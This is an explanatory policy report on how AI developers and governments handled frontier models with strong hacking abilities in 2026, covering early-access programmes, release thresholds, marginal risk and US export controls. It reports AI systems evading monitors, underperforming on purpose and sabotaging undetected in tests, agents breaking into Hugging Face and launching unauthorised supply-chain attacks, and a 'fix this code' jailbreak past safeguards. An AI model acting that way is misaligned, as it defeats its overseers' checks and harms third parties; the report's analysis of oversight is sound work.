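Money is another barrier. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, and OpenAI advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders on its *Daybreak* page. Credits pay for scanning, but a small organisation may still have nobody to install the fixes.

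### What admitted firms gain

Companies with early access can fix their own products before competitors can. They can also find flaws that others miss and sell services based on a model their rivals can't use. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Glasswing's members could also share up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million each if split evenly among the first 50 or so.

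Membership is also good advertising. Anthropic didn't name the organisations it added in June, but Tenable, Netskope, Rubrik and several other technology companies soon announced their membership, according to SecurityWeek. When the software company ArmorCode joined the Cyber Verification Program, its product chief told SecurityBrief that its teams could now reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary.

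The AI developers benefit too, because they can charge for a model they consider too dangerous for general release. They also sell security products, so they may be deciding whether to admit a competitor. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase can't guarantee approval. If each company published how many applicants it rejects and why, it would be easier to judge whether either favours its best customers.

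### Would a short delay do as well?

Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview to itself for a few months and used the time to improve its safeguards. Defenders would have lost their early start, but no partner could have leaked access. The forum group might still have gained access, since it used a supplier's systems.

Early access helped organisations that could act on it quickly, such as Mozilla, but many open-source maintainers couldn't keep up with the reports. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, but its safeguards blocked most offensive work. In October, Anthropic wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

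A direct test would compare programs whose makers had early access with similar programs whose makers didn't. After the restricted period, researchers could run the same model, without safeguards, on the old and current versions of each program. Suppose the number of exploitable flaws fell from 100 to 40 in the early-access group and from 100 to 80 in the other. Ordinary maintenance would explain 20 of the repairs, and early access about 40 more. Delaying the release without giving anyone early access would have produced only the first 20, unless the makers used the time to search with other tools.

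This comparison works only if the groups are alike, but Anthropic chose unusually capable partners. A lottery would solve this problem. Demand for Red Team Access already exceeds Anthropic's capacity to review applications on time, so the company could admit equally qualified applicants in random order and compare those admitted early with those still waiting.

Researchers would then have to subtract any harm done through stolen accounts or by dishonest members, and count a repair only once users had installed it. They would also need to know when attackers got a comparable model, because only repairs installed before then would count in favour of early access. If attackers took four to seven months, the lag AISI found for two open-weight models, a repair installed after a year would be too late.

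## How do developers decide when and in what form to release a model?

In 2026, Anthropic withheld one model from the public, sold the next with strict safeguards, and later paused the release of new ones. OpenAI delayed parts of its strongest model's development, then sold the model to the general public with the company's highest cyber rating. Both companies consider how much harm a model could help someone do and whether their safeguards are strong enough to prevent it. Each company sets its own standards and judges whether its models meet them.

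### The options

A developer that chooses *general release* makes a model available to any customer. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can add restrictions later or take the model down. If it publishes the model's parameters, it can do neither, because other people will have copies.

The companies with the strongest closed models now mostly choose general release with safeguards. Anyone can buy access, but the model refuses some requests and classifiers block others. A developer can instead limit the model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

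A developer can also delay releasing the model. A delay costs money and keeps the model from defenders, so it is worthwhile only if someone uses the time, for example to repair flaws or build a better classifier.

The last option is never to release the model. This keeps it away from malicious customers, but it can still cause harm from inside the company. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to sell. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and customer use.

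### Cyber thresholds in the companies' frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set *thresholds*, levels of model ability at which the developer promises to take extra precautions. The table gives OpenAI's two upper cyber thresholds and, as they stood in February 2026, those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
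| OpenAI: High | Remove bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Have adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Have adequate safeguards during development as well as before release |
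| Anthropic: Cyber Operations | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Test the model and consider limiting access, with no fixed set of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Make a written case that the safeguards are adequate, which a governance body must approve before general release |

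None of these thresholds bans a release. OpenAI can release a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Those safeguards have to protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Anthropic's framework left more to judgement, because it tied no particular safeguard to cyber capabilities.

The frameworks' wording is also open to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nobody has defined how much help counts as "significant", and that companies disagree on what a well-protected target is. The frameworks focus on unskilled attackers and mostly lack thresholds for help to skilled, well-funded groups, though such groups may be able to do the most damage.

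One threshold in Meta's framework depends partly on how fast defenders work. A model reaches it if it can find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. If defenders got faster, the same model could fall below the threshold, which couldn't happen if the threshold measured only the model's skill.

Companies have moved through these levels quickly. OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026, and its first with a Critical rating in September.

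### Marginal risk

Amazon's threshold counts only the help that a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This is the idea behind marginal risk, which compares the world with a release to the world without it:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without the release

Suppose attackers do $100 million of damage a month with their current tools, and would do $150 million with a new model that has no safeguards. Releasing the model would add $50 million of damage a month. Now suppose a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model in six months. From then on, attackers will do $150 million of damage a month whatever the first developer does, so releasing now adds six months of extra damage, or $300 million. Waiting three months would reduce the added damage to $150 million, and waiting six months would reduce it to zero.

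How far behind rivals are therefore matters as much as the model's skill. The same model would add $100 million in damage if rivals were two months behind and $600 million if they were a year behind. If safeguards prevent four-fifths of the extra damage, releasing the model immediately adds $10 million a month, or $60 million over the six months before the rival catches up.

If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither release adds anything by this measure, yet damage rises by half. A government that relied on this measure for every release could therefore approve them all while total harm kept growing.

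The calculation also assumes that the release doesn't help the rival catch up.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In the AI Security Institute's tests, two Chinese open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. The gap looks wider for writing exploits, since Moonshot's Kimi K3, also Chinese, never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, which Mythos Preview had often done.

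Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation benchmarks. If open-weight models follow that trend four to seven months behind, one would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough, because Epoch AI's range for the lead is three to thirteen months, which widens the window to between November 2026 and December 2027, and because the trend may have sped up since.

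In May 2026, Anthropic forecast that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. If models with safeguards count, the forecast came true early, because Anthropic's own Fable 5 went on sale in June and GPT-6 Astra in September. If "widely available" means that attackers can run such a model without safeguards, Kimi K3's results suggest that the forecast hasn't come true yet. The estimate above is that this will happen near the end of Anthropic's window or shortly after it, so the forecast is still plausible.

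Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, probably shortens the lag. A developer can have the stronger model debug thousands of programs, save every step, and train its own model to reproduce them. This costs much less than working out by trial and error how an agent should do the work. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that Moonshot had targeted coding and tool use, among other skills. These are accusations against competitors, and they don't show how many months the copying saved.

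If safeguards stop Fable 5 from writing exploits, a rival with a weaker model won't find any in the answers it copies. But the rival still gets examples of excellent debugging, and Anthropic's Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits without any training on cyber tasks. Blocking exploits may therefore slow the spread of hacking skill without stopping it.

Distillation can greatly increase the marginal risk of a release. Suppose the developer in the example releases its model with safeguards, and the rival uses that model's answers to finish its own open-weight model in four months instead of six. The release adds $10 million a month for the first four months. For the next two, attackers have a dangerous open-weight model they wouldn't otherwise have had yet, which adds $50 million a month. The total is $140 million, compared with $60 million without distillation. Limiting a model to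 about 50 organisations, as Anthropic did in April, makes this copying much harder.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same decision with GPT-2, a model that wrote text. In February 2019, the company said it would release only a small version because it worried people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It said at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

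Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and researchers complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't run. In August, two graduate students published their own model of the same size, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing. After that, withholding OpenAI's model could do very little to prevent misuse.

The lack of misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to delay GPT-2's release, because the model may have been harmless from the start or the delay may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI also had to guess in 2019 how much damage convincing text might do, whereas a company that withholds a model for its hacking skills today can at least count the exploits the model writes.

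### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking skill. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger, as critics had thought of OpenAI in 2019. The model did turn out to be much better than earlier ones at writing exploits, though its improvement at finding flaws was less clear.

If exploits are the unusual danger, a service that finds flaws and suggests patches should add less risk than direct access to the model. Anthropic offered partners the model itself in April and only later built such a service.

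Nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, the company sold a new model to the public as Fable 5 and to vetted users as Mythos 5. It justified the public version by arguing that Fable 5, with its safeguards, gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. This claim about marginal risk depends on the classifiers working. Someone who gets past them for long enough could get as much help as Mythos 5 provides, which is far more than Opus 4.8 does.

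Security professionals said that Fable 5 blocked their routine work, while the US government doubted that its safeguards were strong enough. The day after the launch, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". The government took Fable 5 off the market within weeks over a finding that Anthropic considered minor.

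### The Astra models

OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra, a model in development, might reach the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI was already tightening its controls because of the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to sell. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

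OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools inside the company. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the model unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

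On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". Anthropic had given its partners a Mythos-class model nine weeks before the public could buy one. OpenAI's plan gave defenders only a few days' lead, although it initially limited the model's help with advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

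The case for releasing GPT-6 Astra rested on better safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also screen requests, so the 8.5% that the model didn't refuse isn't the failure rate of the whole system. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

The evidence on monitoring was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found these weaknesses mainly by instructing the model to hide, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often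 than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, monitoring is OpenAI's second layer of protection against unauthorised actions, and it depends partly on reading the model's reasoning.

OpenAI defined the Critical threshold, ran most of the tests, and decided the safeguards were good enough. The AI Security Institute later tested the model on its hardest simulated network, and the result supports the rating. But the institute ran that test without the cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether the model was safe to release.

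OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the second model to be rated Critical. Astra came less than eleven weeks after the first, a shorter gap than the one between OpenAI's first High rating and its first Critical one. Its release needed no new category of safeguard.

### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November, Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic, which some news reports described as one. He wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because it had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the classifiers improve.

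Anthropic made a separate decision to delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). No specific incident led to the decision, and the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of another frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

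A classifier that is good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. If a jailbreak gets a minor bug from one model and a complete attack from its successor, the same failure rate causes much more harm. The release pause is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement, earlier that month, that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as before despite blocking fewer requests. The pause applies to new models, so customers can still buy Fable 5.2.

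Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These transfers are harder to reverse quickly than an announcement, so they are better evidence that Anthropic means to use the delay for this work.

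Some critics doubt that a leading company should decide the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while it called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applies equally to all companies would help whoever is ahead. A delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself has the opposite effect, so the November decisions partly answer this objection, but they don't settle who should decide. Others think the company is moving too fast despite its delays. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

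### What a company gains and loses by waiting

The most obvious cost of delaying a release is lost revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each week of delay would cost about $130 million, and six weeks would cost about $780 million. The 10% is an assumption, and customers may buy the older models in the meantime. The cost would be higher if some of them switched permanently to a rival.

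Anthropic can afford a loss of that size. It raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Ortutay. Its shares also rose roughly 7% after the announcement of the delays. Investors may have liked the caution, but they had also heard rumours over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so one day's share price can't show how much either contributed to the rise.

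Strict safeguards on a released model can interrupt paying customers. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work that seems unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may get a chance to review a paused action and continue, but if the monitor stops a task that a company runs through its own software, the task ends. Long automated tasks bring in a lot of money, so developers have a financial reason to relax the safeguards. A company that does so gains those customers immediately, while any harm may appear months later and fall on other people.

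Limiting access can also hurt defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before strong offensive skills become widespread. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for general release, which would give attackers access during the same period.

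Legal liability gives companies only some of the incentive they need to be careful. A developer whose model helps someone attack a thousand small firms may never have to pay most of them, because the victims may not know which model the attacker used. A company's own risk ratings can also either help or hurt it in court. Rating a model Critical is evidence that the company tested for danger, but also that it knew about the danger. If judges treated such a rating mainly as an admission, companies would have a reason to test less or publish less.

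Calling a model dangerous is also good publicity, since customers infer that the model is powerful. Withholding Mythos Preview led organisations to lobby for access. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", two days after confirming that it was the company's first Critical model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) But a warning can be true even if the company benefits from it. Outside testers' findings and the amount of revenue the company gives up are a better basis for judging the warning.

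Developers' wish to move first affects all of these decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top". For example, when new staff say they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

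The argument is hard to test, because a company that stays ahead mainly for profit could behave the same way. Visible delays are the best evidence for it, especially if rivals copy them. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic says its delay in training didn't follow an incident.

### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers can check a company's claims before customers get the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has done much of this work, but it didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before the model launched on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave similar US organisations access but declined to submit the model to the UK institute. It was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an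 Anthropic model before release. The decision prompted fears that US developers were becoming more protectionist.

Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, which limited the immediate risk. However, Anthropic sold the public a model with the same parameters and more safeguards, called Fable 5.1. British officials therefore missed a chance to measure what the model could do without those safeguards before the public could try to get past them. US testers may have found the same problems the institute would have. But the institute had tested several earlier models on ranges it had built itself, so its absence also made Mythos 5.1 harder to compare with those models.

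OpenAI did have the institute evaluate its strongest model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The institute also examined how easily monitors could follow what the model was doing.

A second tester is useful because a company that has just had an accident will test for that accident, while outsiders are more likely to try something else. For example, it was the institute that found GPT-6 Astra's tendency to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks.

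Pre-release tests cover only the finished model, so both companies have also begun letting outsiders work inside their organizations. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to the evaluators METR and SecureBio and to the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. These assessors work in a secure area on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings.

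Assessors inside a company can examine what an outside test of the model would miss, such as whether warnings reach the right staff. At OpenAI, they didn't before the Hugging Face break-in. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the company still decides whether to release the model. An assessor who depends on the company for access may also hesitate to publish a harsh report. Rules on publication protect against this only if the assessor can use them without losing access to the next model.

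## What have governments done to restrict dual-use models?

In June 2026, the US government used export law to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Governments had earlier used export law to try to control hacking tools, but found that the rules also covered defenders' work.

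### The Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software"

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 states in 2015, agree by consensus on which arms and dual-use goods to control, and each state then writes the resulting lists into its own law. In December 2013 they added tools for making and using "intrusion software". Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they had meant to curb the trade in large commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that security researchers use.

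Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items”*, set out the arrangement's definition of intrusion software. A program has to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and it also has to either take or change data or change another program's "standard execution path" so that that program runs instructions from outside. The arrangement controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the "technology" needed to develop it. It didn't control intrusion software itself, apparently so that researchers could still exchange samples.

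The drafters wanted to describe what software does without judging what anyone intends to do with it. Bratus (2015) argues in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that this failed because a program's only standard execution path is the one its programmers intended. The definition therefore covers almost anything that makes a program do what its programmers didn't plan, including patches. For example, an engineer who repairs a server without switching it off needs software that finds parts of a program at randomised memory addresses and inserts new instructions. That software arguably defeats a protection and changes the execution path, so it meets both halves of the definition.

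The control on technology went even further, because it covered knowledge as well as programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft of the US rules, covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the bureau would normally have refused one for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities. An American who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence before telling the company how the flaw worked.

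Companies, universities and others objected in more than 300 public comments, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, and the US returned to negotiations in 2016 and 2017. Katie Moussouris, who later read the Amazon paper on Fable 5, served on the US expert group. In 2017 the member countries agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, according to a later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security. They also exempted products that only deliver basic software updates.

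Defenders waited four years for the exemptions, which made the controls workable by again taking purpose into account. A researcher can now send an explanation of a flaw to the maintainer for repair under an exemption, but she may need a licence to sell the same explanation to a surveillance company.

### From a voluntary framework to a licence

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and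 to work with officials on selecting those partners. The order states that its section on these arrangements does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out on 9 June. However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

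On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the "fix this code" technique his researchers had used to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence to export either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 pm.

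### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Export controls usually work through published lists that apply to every seller. Lutnick instead sent an *"is informed" letter*, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This is much faster than changing a list. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that such a letter, unlike a licence decision, doesn't need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global (2026)).

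The letter also relied on the *deemed export* rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's home country. Under Lutnick's reading, letting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco use Fable 5 would count as an export to Canada.

Anthropic could estimate a customer's location from an internet address, but it had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality. A company's staff might include people from twenty countries, and Anthropic's own foreign employees needed licences too, so Anthropic cut off everyone's access. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that the government wanted this outcome and that export controls were merely the legal tool it had available.

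### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

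Lutnick's final letter records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic said that before broadly releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will let officials test the model and its safeguards, with help from its staff. It will also share significant jailbreaks quickly and show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. It promised computing power and research teams for joint work, and help with a voluntary standard for all leading developers.

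Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### The administration's case

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a fuller account given on 13 June by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full cyber abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused to fix the problem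 or withdraw the model. Sacks thought Anthropic could hardly call the problem minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In July, Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another motive, a suspicion that a Chinese group had already reached Mythos. Anthropic says officials never mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. Some Democrats shared the administration's concern, including Senator Mark Kelly, who called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning"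 and agreed with the action, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The administration didn't need to show that anyone had used the technique in an attack. If a jailbreak might give users access to the capabilities of a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public, a short suspension while experts examined it could be reasonable. That argument is strongest for the first few days and gets weaker once testers find that much less capable models can produce the same results, as Anthropic did in its tests.

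### The objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and it concerned a narrow technique. Every developer's safeguards have some weaknesses of this kind, so Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

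More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, which they argued had taken the best tools away from defenders. Luta Security, Moussouris's company, compared the order with the 2013 Wassenaar controls, saying both restricted defensive work and did little to slow attackers. Moussouris knows both cases well, but she had also signed the open letter. The comparison is fair for the researchers' technique, since they had asked the model to repair code, but less fair for the models as a whole, because Mythos 5 could write exploits that other models on sale could not.

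Lawyers questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote access to software as outside its controls. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June.

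The government could reply that users can extract part of a model's skill through distillation. Harvard Law Review points to a precedent that weakens this argument. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers may not count as a controlled release just because they can be used for distillation.

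The legal basis also fitted the order poorly. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but he applied it to foreigners from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had met that provision's consultation and public notice requirements (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

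### What the controls changed

Attackers probably lost little from the suspension. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale, and both could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model that week to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. The suspension would have mattered more if someone had been close to finding a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's skills throughout a long attack, but no tester had found one. If a Chinese group did have access to Mythos, the shutdown would have cut it off, though Anthropic could have done the same by closing the group's account, if it had identified the account.

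The harm to defenders was clearer. Approved US organisations went two weeks without Mythos 5, about as long as it took, on average, to patch one of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. They could still use older models, so the delay probably postponed some repairs rather than preventing them. Partners abroad waited longer and also learned that a US official could remove their tools in an evening, which gives them a reason to rely on weaker or Chinese models. The new classifier that Anthropic built to satisfy the government did more lasting harm, because it blocked more harmless coding requests.

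Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its newest models, but its revenue still grew strongly that summer. The larger change was in its relationship with the government, and it affected other companies too. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which it called a short-term step. The executive order's framework is voluntary mainly in name. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path.

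### Other ways to control a model or its use

The main government measures differ in whether they restrict the model, its users, or how it is used, or impose duties on its developer.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Anthropic | Withdrawn, but Commerce may reimpose them | Two named models, by the user's nationality |
| Early government access under the June order | Voluntary | The developer's duties |
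| US vulnerability clearinghouse | Ordered in June, voluntary for companies | Defensive use, by coordinating searches and repairs |
| US computer-crime law | In force | Harmful use |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August | The developer's duties and the model's access to the market |
| China's draft export list | Proposed in October | The model, when a company deploys it abroad |
| Amodei's plan for US legislation | Proposed in November | The developer's duties and the training of risky models |

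Computer-crime law deals with dual use most directly, because the legality of an act depends on whether the computer's owner gave permission. The June order directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and they can seldom arrest a spy in another country.

The June order also told the Treasury, working with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, to form a clearinghouse within 30 days. Companies that join would coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find, and decide which patches should come first. This could spare maintainers from duplicate reports. The clearinghouse doesn't restrict access to models, but the information it collects is also dual-use, since a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to anyone who stole it. The NSA also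 spies on foreign computers, so it has its own uses for unpatched flaws. Open-source projects already lacked people to write patches, and better coordination doesn't provide them.

The European Commission has broader formal powers. Since August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. But a model that can break into networks may also be the best one available for repairing them. If the Commission blocked such a model, European hospitals and banks would lose access to it, while an attacker elsewhere could still use it against them. Market restrictions also do little about a model that causes harm before its release, as OpenAI's internal model did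 at Hugging Face.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's October report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, says a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. In June, the US had treated that kind of use as an export. The Chinese draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for new releases.

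The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, but the draft seems better suited to keeping valuable technology in China. A foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through its website, or download an open-weight model that is already public. In both cases, any protection would have to come from the developer's safeguards or the police.

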